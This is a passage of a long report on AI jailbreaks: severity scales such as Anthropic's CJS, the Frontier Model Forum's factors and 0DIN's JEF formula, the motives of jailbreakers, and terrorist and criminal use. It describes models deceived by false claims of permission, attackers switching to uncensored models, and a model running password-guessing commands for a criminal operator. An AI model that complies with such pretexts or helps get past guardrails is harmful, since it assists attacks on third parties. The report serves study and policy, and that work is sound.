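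Capability gain and ease of weaponisation involve different skills. A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain if its output would help an expert hacker and not just a beginner. Ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak could require an expert prompter and still give a mediocre hacker abilities far beyond their own. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If a model lists 200 supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs expertise to pick them out, so the jailbreak has saved them less work.

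*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports examples of Anthropic's highest and lowest ratings. For example, Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's guardrails across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a jailbreak that produces a simple SQL injection example like those in common tutorials.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

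Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a rating can change over time. Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, a logging component that a huge number of programs use, and it became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool or model could, they would have gained a way into a large share of the world's servers, so the capability gain would have been high.

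If someone used the same jailbreak today and got the same answer, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell and anyone can read about it. The rating would therefore be CJS-0. It differs from the earlier rating only because the baseline, meaning the tools an attacker would have without the jailbreak, has changed.

A jailbreak can therefore score very high on breadth and still get the lowest rating. For example, a prompt might make a model answer questions about every known type of cyberattack, at the level of an introductory textbook. It would score highly on three axes because it works on dozens of subjects, needs no skill and is all over the internet. But its capability gain is zero because the textbook already exists, so its overall rating is CJS-0. This is why the number of universal jailbreaks in a test like FAR.AI's isn't a direct measure of harm,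 even though breadth makes a jailbreak worse when the answers are useful.

The Fable 5 bypass would also get CJS-0 if Anthropic is right about what other models can do. Anthropic drafted the scale within weeks of the suspension, and the scale's most important axis is the one the company's defence depended on. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still sensible, and it follows the idea of marginal risk, which people used in AI policy before the dispute. But a company that has just faced a severity judgement has an obvious interest in how others make the next one. Techzine criticised Anthropic for trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry.

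### The Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own scale for cyber jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) likens it to CVSS in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Kumari lists four factors: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery.

The Forum's factors correspond closely to Anthropic's four axes, but the wording differs in ways that could affect a rating. The Forum's second factor, capability scope, covers how broad or powerful the unlocked capability is, while Anthropic's breadth axis covers only how many things a technique works on. A jailbreak that unlocks one very powerful ability could therefore score high on capability scope but low on breadth.

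The Forum describes version 1.0 as an initial release that it will test on different jailbreaks, and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. A scale backed by several competing developers is more likely to be widely used than one company's draft, but it still comes from the companies whose products it would rate.

### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, rates them in another way. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* also takes CVSS as its inspiration, but the resulting method works by fixed arithmetic and covers several subjects besides cybersecurity. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives this formula for a score out of ten:

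Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

Each variable runs from 0 to 1:

- BV is the share of the tested vendors (the companies that make the models) whose models the jailbreak affects.
- BM is the share of the tested models that it affects.
- RT, or retargetability, is the share of the tested subjects on which it works.
- FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the forbidden answers.

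0DIN's example is a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average fidelity of 80 per cent. Multiplying each value by its weight and then by ten gives the points it adds to the score:

| Variable | Value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BV (vendors) | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| BM (models) | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| RT (subjects) | 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.667 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
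| FD (fidelity) | 80% = 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The points add up to 6.95.

The formula has the advantage of being easy to check. Two people with the same test results will always get the same score, without having to agree on what attackers could otherwise do. But the score depends on what 0DIN decides to test. If 0DIN tested 31 models, the maximum, and the jailbreak still worked on only the same seven, the score would fall to 6.24. If the jailbreak worked on two subjects out of five instead of two out of three, the original score would fall to 6.15. In March 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) described seven scoring attributes, but the framework's own page lists five standard tests, so a reader needs to know which set a score is based on.

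The formula has no term for capability gain. Fidelity measures whether an answer contains the forbidden material in sufficient detail, but not whether the attacker could have found it elsewhere. One of 0DIN's five standard tests asks a model to reproduce the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, which is on sale in any bookshop. Another concerns nerve agents. A model that reproduces the chapter perfectly gets full marks for fidelity, just as it would for a perfect answer about the nerve agent. (Copying the chapter may harm the copyright owner, but it gives the user no dangerous ability.)

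The table compares 0DIN's example with two invented jailbreaks, again assuming five vendors and ten models.

| Jailbreak | BV | BM | RT | FD | 0DIN score | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN's example | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.667 | 0.8 | 6.95 | Unknown |
| Works on every model and subject, but gives only textbook answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 9.4 | Zero |
| Works on one leading model and one subject, and gives expert help that no other tool offers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 3.65 | Very high |

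The harmless textbook jailbreak scores more than twice as high as the dangerous one. In the last row, the most capable model in the world counts as one model out of ten, and retargetability is zero because the technique works on only one subject. Anthropic's scale would reverse the order. The textbook jailbreak would get CJS-0, while the dangerous one would start with the top score for capability gain, and a grader could raise its level further if the result was severe enough.

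0DIN's ranking makes more sense for a bounty programme. A technique that works on five companies' models requires five repairs, so it is worth more to the people who need to make them. The programme also applies a rough baseline of its own by excluding jailbreaks that work only on models from xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because 0DIN has found these models too willing to ignore their content policies. But this rule concerns how hard the guardrails are to break, not whether the answers are dangerous. A government deciding whether to restrict a model would learn little from a JEF score.

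### Who sets the baseline

A scale that includes capability gain can give almost any result if the graders disagree about the baseline for measuring it. Developers faced this problem before they tried to rate jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which covers model risks in general, describes the choice of baseline as an open question that the industry might resolve with common practices.

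One disagreement is about which tools to count. Anthropic's baseline includes scanners, public hacking software and other AI models, but it is less clear whether it includes those models only as they normally behave or also after someone has jailbroken them. This made no difference in the Fable 5 case, because Anthropic says the other models needed no bypass, but it could decide the rating in other cases. FAR.AI, for example, could jailbreak Grok 4.5 for about $58. If the baseline includes a jailbroken Grok, then jailbreaking any model that is no more capable than Grok gives an attacker almost nothing new, and developers would get lower severity ratings because a competitor had neglected its guardrails. If the baseline excludes jailbroken models, graders will overstate what the attacker has gained, since jailbreaking Grok costs so little.

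Graders also need to agree on whose abilities they are measuring. On Anthropic's scale, output gets the top score for capability gain if it matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work. That suits cybersecurity, where many simple attacks are already available to beginners. A scale for biological jailbreaks would need a different standard for the top score, because the main worry there is help for novices.

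Mitchell reports that under Anthropic's framework a jailbreak can also be severe if it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources that an attack requires. So a jailbreak can be severe even if an existing tool can eventually do the same thing, for example if the old method takes a skilled person a month and the jailbroken model takes an hour. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 tests compares which results the models could produce, but not how long they took or what they cost.

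### When weaker models catch up

Cheaper, more efficient models are quickly getting better at hacking. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that researchers are increasingly worried about these models as well as the leading ones. Each improvement in the cheaper models reduces how much capability an attacker gains by jailbreaking a better one.

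A rating can fall even when the danger has grown. Log4Shell's rating fell to zero largely because defenders know about the flaw, can detect it and have a repair, so finding it again does little harm. The rating for a jailbreak of the leading model also falls when a cheap model becomes able to find new flaws, but the world is then more dangerous, because more people can do what the jailbreak allows.

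Suppose attackers can jailbreak five public models and get the same harmful help from each. Each jailbreak has a capability gain of zero when measured against the other four models, so all five are rated CJS-0. Each developer can truthfully say that repairing its own model alone would change nothing. But the problem is still serious, and the developers could solve it together, because attackers would lose this help if all five models were repaired.

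A developer can therefore reasonably respond to a low rating by repairing something else first, but the rating gives a government only weak evidence that there is no danger. One solution would be to publish two ratings. The first would use the tools available on the day as its baseline, to help a developer set priorities. The second would use a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed before any AI model could do the task, to show how much danger the models together add. Both ratings would need a date, since Anthropic's example shows that a correct rating can become wrong without any change to the model.

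The most capable models are improving too, so capability gain won't necessarily fall to zero. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test that the UK's AISI reported in December. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in, and asked models to take over the company's research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

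If a jailbreak unlocked all of that ability, its capability gain over GPT-5.6 Sol would be large. But AISI ran the models with their safeguards turned off. An attacker would have to keep a jailbreak working for many hours, and classifiers could interrupt it at any point in the run. The simulated network also had no security staff to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is closer to what the jailbreak scales rate. Its results show a wide gap between two generations of models at autonomous hacking, but they can't be converted directly into a capability gain score.

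### Who does the grading

Everyone who might grade a jailbreak has an interest in the result. A low rating spares the developer an urgent repair and bad publicity. A researcher who hopes for a reward or recognition benefits from a high one. Officials may prefer to overreact, because people will blame them more for an attack than for an unnecessary restriction. In practice, the developer usually makes the final decision. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that AI companies listen to FAR.AI, which he leads, but dispute the severity of its findings and decide by themselves when to fix the flaws. This account comes from an organization that reports jailbreaks, but Anthropic's dispute with the hacker in June followed the same pattern.

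Anthropic's rule that graders may raise a calculated level but not lower it offers some protection against a developer's bias, but not in the first step, when the grader scores capability gain. A public, easy and broad jailbreak gets CJS-0 if the grader gives it a zero for capability gain, but it could end up several levels higher with a one, because the other three scores then count in full. The most important judgement is therefore whether existing tools can do the same thing, and a developer and an outside researcher are most likely to disagree on it.

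Discoverability poses a different problem. A jailbreak can score zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but it gets the maximum score once it is public. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak therefore raises its severity rating. This accurately reflects the danger, but it means that a rating can change overnight and that the person who reported the jailbreak can change it.

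To measure capability gain properly, an outside grader has to know what the model can do without its guardrails, try the jailbreak on difficult targets and run the same tasks on other models. Few people have the access this requires. Government institutes are the most obvious candidates, since they already test some models before release. In its June post, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners early access to its most advanced models and their guardrails, and to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. With that access, CAISI could have tried Amazon's technique on hard targets itself instead of relying on Anthropic's assessment or a report about easy targets.

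## Jailbreaking as a benefit and as a harm

A severity rating describes what a jailbreak could do for an attacker, but many people who jailbreak models do not intend an attack. Some do it for fun, some to find flaws and some to commit crimes. Whether jailbreaking is a service or an attack depends partly on who does it and why.

### Who jailbreaks, and why

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) is an early study of why people deliberately make language models misbehave. In the weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who did this, including professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

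Most of the paper's participants, meaning more than 14, jailbroke models for fun. Some played games, such as getting a model to give a recipe for methamphetamine or explain how to raise the dead. Many were curious about what the models could do, and some used them to make art. Others wanted work or attention. One participant hoped to be hired to do it, and another got ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, in a post that about 100,000 people saw.

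Many participants were also worried about the technology. One wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have it under control. Another wanted to warn developers that some applications were unsafe to build while nobody could fix prompt injection.

Inie and colleagues first approached the people who discussed jailbreaking most openly online, then asked them to suggest others. Criminals were unlikely to turn up in such a sample, or to admit to crimes if they did. The researchers also included the absence of malice in their definition of the activity. Their study is good evidence that harmless motives were common in the public jailbreaking community of the time, but it can't show what share of all jailbreakers mean harm.

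People jailbreak for other reasons too. Novelists may want violent or sexual scenes that a model refuses to write. One participant in the study wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the Marvel character Drax, but had to settle for a story in which they discussed their feelings. People in authoritarian countries may want answers about subjects their government censors. Some people object on principle to a company restricting what a model can say. It is unclear how common these motives are.

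People who mean no harm can still cause it. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a self-spreading program that brought down much of the early internet. According to an account that Inie and colleagues quote, he did it "simply to see if it could be done".

### Evidence of terrorist and criminal use

The most detailed evidence of terrorists using AI comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge University researcher who studies Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. A former commander described workshops in 2023 or 2024 where foreign trainers, probably from the Islamic State network, taught dozens of members to use chatbots (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*).

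The training included jailbreaking. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* reports that the movement's factions then set up AI units with paid subscriptions. These units answered fighters' questions about captured weapons, explosives and planned raids. One former member told Juelich that they had received answers to everything they asked.

That is probably an exaggeration. Juelich herself concluded that users got around "some safeguards", according to a quotation in ADF Magazine. She relies on the memories of former members, who may not have known whether a chatbot's advice was any good. Her evidence is also fairly old. Chow reports that Boko Haram was using the tools as recently as mid-2025, while a New York Times article quoted on the blog skybrian says that the methods described generally run only to the end of 2024. Both dates precede the models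 in FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison, so we can't tell from the study how well current guardrails would have held.

Some of the help may not have required a jailbreak. A former fighter said that his group used to send 200 men on an attack, and once lost 60 of them, but learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send 20. Somebody could ask about the size of a raiding party without mentioning terrorism, and a guardrail designed to catch questions about explosives would let the question through.

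In August 2026, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's threat research group Talos, described prompt logs that criminal hackers had left exposed online by mistake. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that the hackers had all levels of skill and mostly used closed models. Talos saw no sophisticated jailbreaks. Usually the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

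| User | How the model responded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A novice building a tool to flood servers with traffic | Accepted a claim that it was for testing a home network, then objected repeatedly | The user already had the basic tool, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
| A bulk mailer | Called the plan "phishing-adjacent", then accepted a claim that the recipients were former customers | A mailing system for tens of millions of records, with persistent faults |
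| A Spanish-speaking hacker targeting cryptocurrency apps | Refused, so the hacker switched to an uncensored model | The hacker's AI agent copied at least one app's database, with more than 1,300 users |
| An apparently legitimate bug hunter | Cooperated | More than 40 catalogued findings, with draft reports |

The last case shows why a developer can't simply train its models to reject every claim of permission. The bug hunter's claim seems to have been true, but the model was no more able to check it than the bulk mailer's.

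Guardrails had some effect. Talos found other users, who looked like novices or people with bad intentions, who frequently received demands for proof of authorisation in the model's responses. The Spanish-speaking hacker lost a lot of time arguing with the first model. But the refusals often came too late, or users could avoid them by changing models. Users' skill mattered more. Experts built powerful systems, while novices got poor tools that they couldn't improve.

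The logs come only from attackers who carelessly exposed them, and Cisco Talos presents them as case studies, so they don't show how often guardrails fail. Cisco also sells protection for AI models. Still, the logs are stronger evidence than interviews because they record what attackers typed and received. Public information about terrorist cases is harder to get because security agencies often don't release details of how suspects used AI, according to DW.

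### Finding flaws before criminals do

People who consider jailbreaking a service usually argue as follows:

1. Criminals look for ways around guardrails.
2. An outsider who finds one first can tell someone able to act on it.
3. That person can act before much harm is done.

The Talos logs support the first premise, although the attackers in them needed to do very little searching. The second premise is true only of jailbreakers who report what they find. Someone who jailbreaks a model at home and tells nobody may be doing no harm, but isn't exposing any flaws.

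The third premise depends mainly on the developer. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, who both test models for jailbreaks, say that companies can usually fix one once they know about it, and that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class. However, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with screenshots of a model giving step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. (Researchers' reporting options, and the legal risks they face, are a separate problem.)

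Outsiders who jailbreak models add something to the work of the professionals whom developers hire to look for flaws. The best objection is that professionals can provide the same benefit without strangers trying to extract dangerous material. But a professional red-teamer in Inie and colleagues' study found an established academic method of little use when first testing language models, and the team ended up doing what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing for six months. Claude Fable 5 was tested for thousands of hours before its release, and Amazon's researchers still got around its guardrails.

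An outsider's discovery of a jailbreak can be useful even when no fix exists, because it lets customers decide what not to trust a model with. The argument justifies much uninvited testing if the tester reports the results. It doesn't justify using the answers a jailbreak produces, and it justifies publishing a working method only if private reporting has failed or would be pointless.

### What adults may read

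The argument from personal freedom starts from the principle that adults may decide what to read, even if the material is offensive or could be misused. Someone who reads about a crime has not committed one. If a jailbreak only produces text for the person who asked for it, it wrongs nobody else, and the company has no better reason to interfere than a librarian would.

Inie and colleagues' participants drew a similar line between output that affects the user and output that affects others. One said of a rude answer in a private chat, "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?", but thought it was bad to trick a public chatbot into insulting other people. This distinction seems right, and it covers much of what hobbyists do. Someone who spends twenty messages trying to make a model swear, for example, has no grounds for being shocked when it does.

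The argument from freedom to read is weaker for answers that do more than inform. A model can adapt instructions to the user's materials, find out why a first attempt failed and write software that works. In one of the operations Talos describes, a model issued more than 500 commands on the operator's behalf, some of them to guess passwords on a website. It tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked. A freedom to read also doesn't oblige a company to write whatever a reader wants, and a chatbot's users include children and people at risk of harming themselves.

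The argument gives developers a good reason not to restrict fiction, rude language or general knowledge very tightly. It doesn't show that they should help with a particular attack, because the people the attack would harm have not agreed to it.

### Whether the information is available anyway

Many jailbreakers also argue that a model's knowledge comes from public text, so its answers can only give people capabilities they could have got from a library or search engine. If that is true, guardrails inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone.

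The first part of this is often correct. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University quoted by Modern Ghana, thinks AI is less likely to lead to new types of attack than to be a "force multiplier" that improves what terrorist groups can already do. The advice to attack with fewer men is already well known.

But his description also shows what is wrong with the conclusion, because public information can still be hard to find, judge and apply, and a chatbot makes all of that easier. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If he is right, the chatbot saved bomb-makers from mistakes that would have injured them or made them give up, even if every fact it gave them was already public.

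People who defend jailbreaking by arguing that the information is already available elsewhere also have to explain why they bother to jailbreak the model. Presumably it is quicker and more convenient than a library, which is a good reason, but the same convenience helps someone with worse intentions. The argument holds for a given answer if existing tools provide it with about the same effort, so a grader has to check this when scoring a jailbreak's capability gain. It has to be judged separately for each forbidden answer, since it is plausible for a common lock-picking method and much less so for help with a failed experiment in a home laboratory.

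### Whose views guardrails impose

Some jailbreakers object more to who decides what a model refuses than to any particular refusal. They argue that guardrails reflect contestable judgements about politics, sex, religion and taste, and that a handful of companies make these judgements, sometimes under government pressure, without giving users a vote. They also hold that it is permissible to bypass restrictions imposed without proper authority.

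The first two premises are largely true. Chinese chatbots, for example, commonly refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Most people outside the Chinese government would applaud a student in China who got such a model to describe them. In milder cases, the judgement about what a model should refuse may be mainly commercial. A participant in Inie and colleagues' study accepted that a company would not want its customer service bot to say offensive things, but doubted that this mattered much beyond the company's interests.

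The third premise is the argument's weak point. A company doesn't need political authority to decline to write something, any more than a newspaper needs it to reject an article. Users who dislike one company's judgement can often choose another model, though this reply is weaker for the student, whose government may block the alternatives.

Guardrails also differ in whose views they reflect. Political censorship reflects the views of a particular group, while almost everyone, whatever their culture, opposes nerve gas attacks. Objecting to political censorship is therefore a reason to get around it, but not to extract weapons instructions. In practice, a universal jailbreak may defeat both kinds of guardrail, so someone who publishes one to help people evade censorship also helps anyone who wants weapons instructions.

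### Whether publishing a jailbreak arms others

The main argument on the other side is that people who want to cause harm but can't find a jailbreak themselves can copy a working prompt that a skilled jailbreaker has posted. This makes an attack more likely only if the post reaches them, the prompt works when they try it, and the model's answer gives them something useful that they couldn't easily have got otherwise.

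Jailbreaks reach hackers and supporters of terrorist groups. The security company Bitsight found a free ChatGPT jailbreak advertised on DarkForums, a hacking forum, and saw that prompts from 2023 were still circulating. Prothom Alo's *এআই দিয়ে কীভাবে বোমা তৈরি, হামলার পরিকল্পনা ও যুদ্ধকৌশল ঠিক করছে আইএস*, a Bengali article based on Al Jazeera's reporting, describes a forum where Islamic State supporters taught one another to evade AI restrictions. Researchers from Tech Against Terrorism had gained access to the forum.

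A three-year-old jailbreak prompt may no longer work on a current model, although FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for two leading models mostly by combining publicly known techniques.

The best reply to the concern that publishing jailbreaks helps criminals is that they don't need the help. The attackers in Talos's logs mostly got what they wanted by making a false claim in plain language. Inie and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which people without special training jailbroke models effectively. If a model is that easy to fool, publishing a clever method gives criminals little extra help.

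But this reply applies only to weak guardrails. In Yu and colleagues' study, participants who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to succeed more often, so knowledge helped even against weak guardrails. It should help more against models that withstand hundreds of expert attempts, because few people could jailbreak those on their own. Publishing a jailbreak therefore does the most damage when the guardrail is strong and the material it blocks is dangerous.

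The size of the audience matters too. If a working universal jailbreak reached 100,000 people, as the *Canterbury Tales* post did, and one reader in 10,000 wanted to do serious harm, ten such people would have it. Most would probably lack the skill or determination to go further, but the person who posted it can't choose who gets it or take it back. A jailbreaker who wants to warn the public can usually avoid this by describing what the model did and leaving out the prompt.

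### Whether a jailbreak frees the model

Some people describe jailbreaking as liberation. On this view the guardrails hold a model captive, and the jailbreaker lets it speak for itself. Several things would have to be true of the model for this to be more than a metaphor:

1. It has preferences or interests of its own, so that something can be good or bad for it.
2. The guardrails work against those preferences.
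3. What it writes after a jailbreak expresses them.
4. Its interest in writing freely outweighs the harm that the answers might do to people.

The first premise is an open question in philosophy, and a jailbreak can't settle it. Even if it is true, the second doesn't follow. Developers train a model to refuse, just as they train it to be helpful, to be polite and to hold a conversation, so it is hard to see why only the refusals should be a cage and everything else the real model. A classifier is a better candidate for a cage, since it sits outside the model and can block an answer the model has already written, though this frustrates the model only if it wanted to give that answer.

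The third premise is the least convincing. A language model can write in the voice of a pirate, a priest or a rebellious AI, depending on the prompt. If a user asks it to play an AI freed from its restrictions, it will probably produce a speech about freedom whether or not it wants anything. Better evidence would be a preference that stayed the same across many differently worded prompts, including ones that didn't hint at what the user hoped to hear.

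Jailbreakers' descriptions of their work don't fit the idea of liberation very well either. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study defined red teaming as getting a model to do something that "you want that its creators did not want", a definition that doesn't mention the model's own wishes. Some participants did describe the model as a captive, but one of them spoke of forcing it to correct itself and another of subjugating it.

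A more careful version of the argument is that training might teach a model to deny preferences it really has, and that jailbreaking could help researchers find out whether this has happened. That is a reason for controlled research on what models report about themselves, but it has little to do with getting a model to explain how to make explosives. The argument for that would still fail at the fourth premise, since even a person's freedom of speech doesn't extend to helping with a bombing.

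### A jailbreak that stayed private

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a well-known jailbreaker who often posts methods for breaking new models soon after their release. In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it. The claim is unverified but plausible, since Gleave and Barton-Cooper mention a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, help with cyberattacks.

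If the jailbreak is real, keeping it from the public was probably right, because a method that defeats strong guardrails across many subjects is the kind most likely to help people do harm who couldn't have found it themselves. But withholding it from everyone, including the developer, would leave the flaw in place, and somebody else may find it and keep it secret or sell it. The decision is easiest to defend if Pliny privately gave the developer the details needed to repair the guardrail.

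Secrecy makes it hard to check whether the jailbreak is real, or whether it is much narrower than Pliny claimed. A jailbreaker gains attention from such a claim and loses nothing if nobody can test it. The developer has an interest in denying the jailbreak, so its denial would not settle the matter either.

Pliny could support a claim like this without publishing the prompt. One way would be to demonstrate it to a government institute or another trusted tester, who would choose the forbidden requests and report how many succeeded. Pliny could also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short code calculated from its text. Nobody could work out the prompt from the code, but if Pliny released the text later, anyone could check that it matched. That would prove that Pliny had the prompt when the hash appeared, but not that it worked. Without such evidence, the claim is a reason for developers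 to investigate but a poor basis for conclusions about any model's security.

### Act, publication and use

The case is hard partly because it involves three decisions. Pliny may have been right to look for a jailbreak and right not to publish it, but neither judgement settles what anyone may do with the answers the jailbreak produces. Other cases involve the same three decisions.

| Case | What the person got past | Who received the method | What happened to the answers |
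|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist who wants a violent scene | A content rule | Nobody | They went into a novel |
| Barton-Cooper's report to xAI | Guardrails on chemical weapons | The developer | He sent redacted evidence to the developer |
| A hobbyist who posts a universal jailbreak | Many guardrails at once | Anyone online | The hobbyist may do nothing with them, but readers may |
| Boko Haram's trainers | Guardrails on weapons and attacks | Fighters | Fighters used them to plan attacks and improve explosives |

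If the answer stays on the user's screen, jailbreaking is at most a breach of the developer's rules. Publishing the jailbreak puts other people at risk, and how much depends on how strong the guardrail was and what it protected. Using the answers to hurt someone is wrong for the same reasons as using a library book to do so, and a person can do it without a jailbreak, as the question about raiding parties shows.

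Groups that appear to disagree about jailbreaking are often talking about different stages of it. The participants in Inie and colleagues' study mostly defended the act itself and saw sharing prompts as teamwork. Only one reported any criticism for it, from somebody who complained that publicising jailbreaks was turning them into a new craze. Gleave and Barton-Cooper jailbreak models themselves, but consider it unsafe to post a powerful method before the developer has fixed the flaw. Juelich studies people who used jailbroken models' answers to prepare attacks. All of them could agree that a hobbyist may test a model, but should keep a dangerous method private and must not use the answers to prepare an attack.

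Developers have a practical reason to treat a jailbreak and the later use of its output together. They can see the requests on their own service but usually not what a user does afterwards, so the jailbreak is the last point at which they can intervene. A rule against all jailbreaking is easy to write and applies to terrorists and novelists alike. However, it is hard to justify to the novelists, and it discourages people who would have reported flaws.

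Some disagreement remains even when everyone is discussing the same stage. Someone who thinks developers fix flaws only under public pressure will accept more risk from publication than someone who trusts them to act on a private report. Evidence of how companies behave, such as their response times, could help resolve this dispute.

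## The law and the reporting of jailbreaks

Someone who finds a way past a model's guardrails has no settled answer to whether the search was legal or whom to tell. The main American law on hacking was written decades before chatbots, and several large developers don't accept reports of jailbreaks through their security programmes.

### Is jailbreaking illegal?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it an offence to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police sergeant had not broken the Act when he took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and not by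 using permitted access for a bad purpose. The Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier can put part of a computer off limits or whether a contract can do so too.

A jailbreaker normally has an account, so the gate to the service is up. Scholars disagree about whether the guardrail is a second gate. Arguably it is, because the developer built it to keep certain material from users and the jailbreaker knowingly got past it. But the user only sent text through the channel provided for it, and the model composed an answer rather than opening a closed file. A guardrail is also an unusual gate because it may refuse a request one day and grant the same request the next. The legal scholars Kendra Albert and Jonathon Penney and the security researcher Ram Shankar Siva Kumar found in 2024 that it was unclear how the Court's test applies to prompts.

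The second view seems stronger for an ordinary jailbreak, which produces an answer that didn't exist until the user asked for it. It is weaker if the prompt retrieves stored information, such as another customer's records, which look much more like the off-limits files in the Court's test. A user who opens a new account after a ban also has a weaker case, because the company has told them to stay out. Prompt injection is the clearest case of unauthorized access, because the outsider never had permission to see the user's files.

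Jailbreaking usually breaks the developer's terms of service, whether or not it violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The developer can close the account or sue for breach of contract, but a breach of contract is not in itself a crime. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however. The policy was also written for research on security flaws, so a researcher who gets a model to write hate speech can't be sure that it applies.

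Copyright law is another possible obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The government grants exemptions every three years on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In 2024 researchers asked for an exemption to test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour, and the Office advised against it. It said that the obstacles they described, such as account bans and terms of service, mostly didn't come from section 1201, and it doubted that prompting a model past its guardrails violated that section. Researchers may therefore not need the exemption, but without it they have no explicit protection. The exemptions granted in that round last until October 2027.

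Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the Justice Department to prosecute people who use AI to attack American computer systems, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The order concerns what people do with a model's help, and attacks on computer systems were already illegal. Little seems to have improved for researchers. In August 2026, Gleave and Barton-Cooper wrote that probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies. They added that companies' protections for security researchers may not cover this work, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

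### Stolen keys and a newspaper's prompts

The legal treatment of a jailbreak can depend heavily on how the person got access to the model. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. According to its complaint, they had collected the access keys of paying customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, built software that used those keys to get past the guardrails on image generation, and sold the result to others. Microsoft's claims included violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

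That claim did not depend on the jailbreaking. If the defendants had used the stolen keys to make harmless pictures, they would still have entered a service without permission, at the expense of the customers whose keys they used. If they had used the same prompts on accounts they had bought themselves, Microsoft could have closed the accounts and sued for breach of contract, but unauthorised access would have been much harder to prove.

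The other dispute began when the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023 and presented examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. It said those results had taken tens of thousands of attempts, with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The newspaper answered that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

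OpenAI made the hacking accusation in a motion to dismiss parts of the lawsuit, not in a claim under the CFAA. It was trying to persuade the judge that ordinary users would never see such output. That is a fair point about how often ChatGPT reproduces articles, but it doesn't make the prompts a break-in, because the Times stole no keys, took nobody's private data, and extracted its own text. In April 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims go ahead, in a ruling that did not depend on whether the prompts were hacking.

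A large developer can discourage jailbreak testing by calling it "hacking", even without going to court, because most independent researchers can't afford to contest the claim there.

### Who accepts reports

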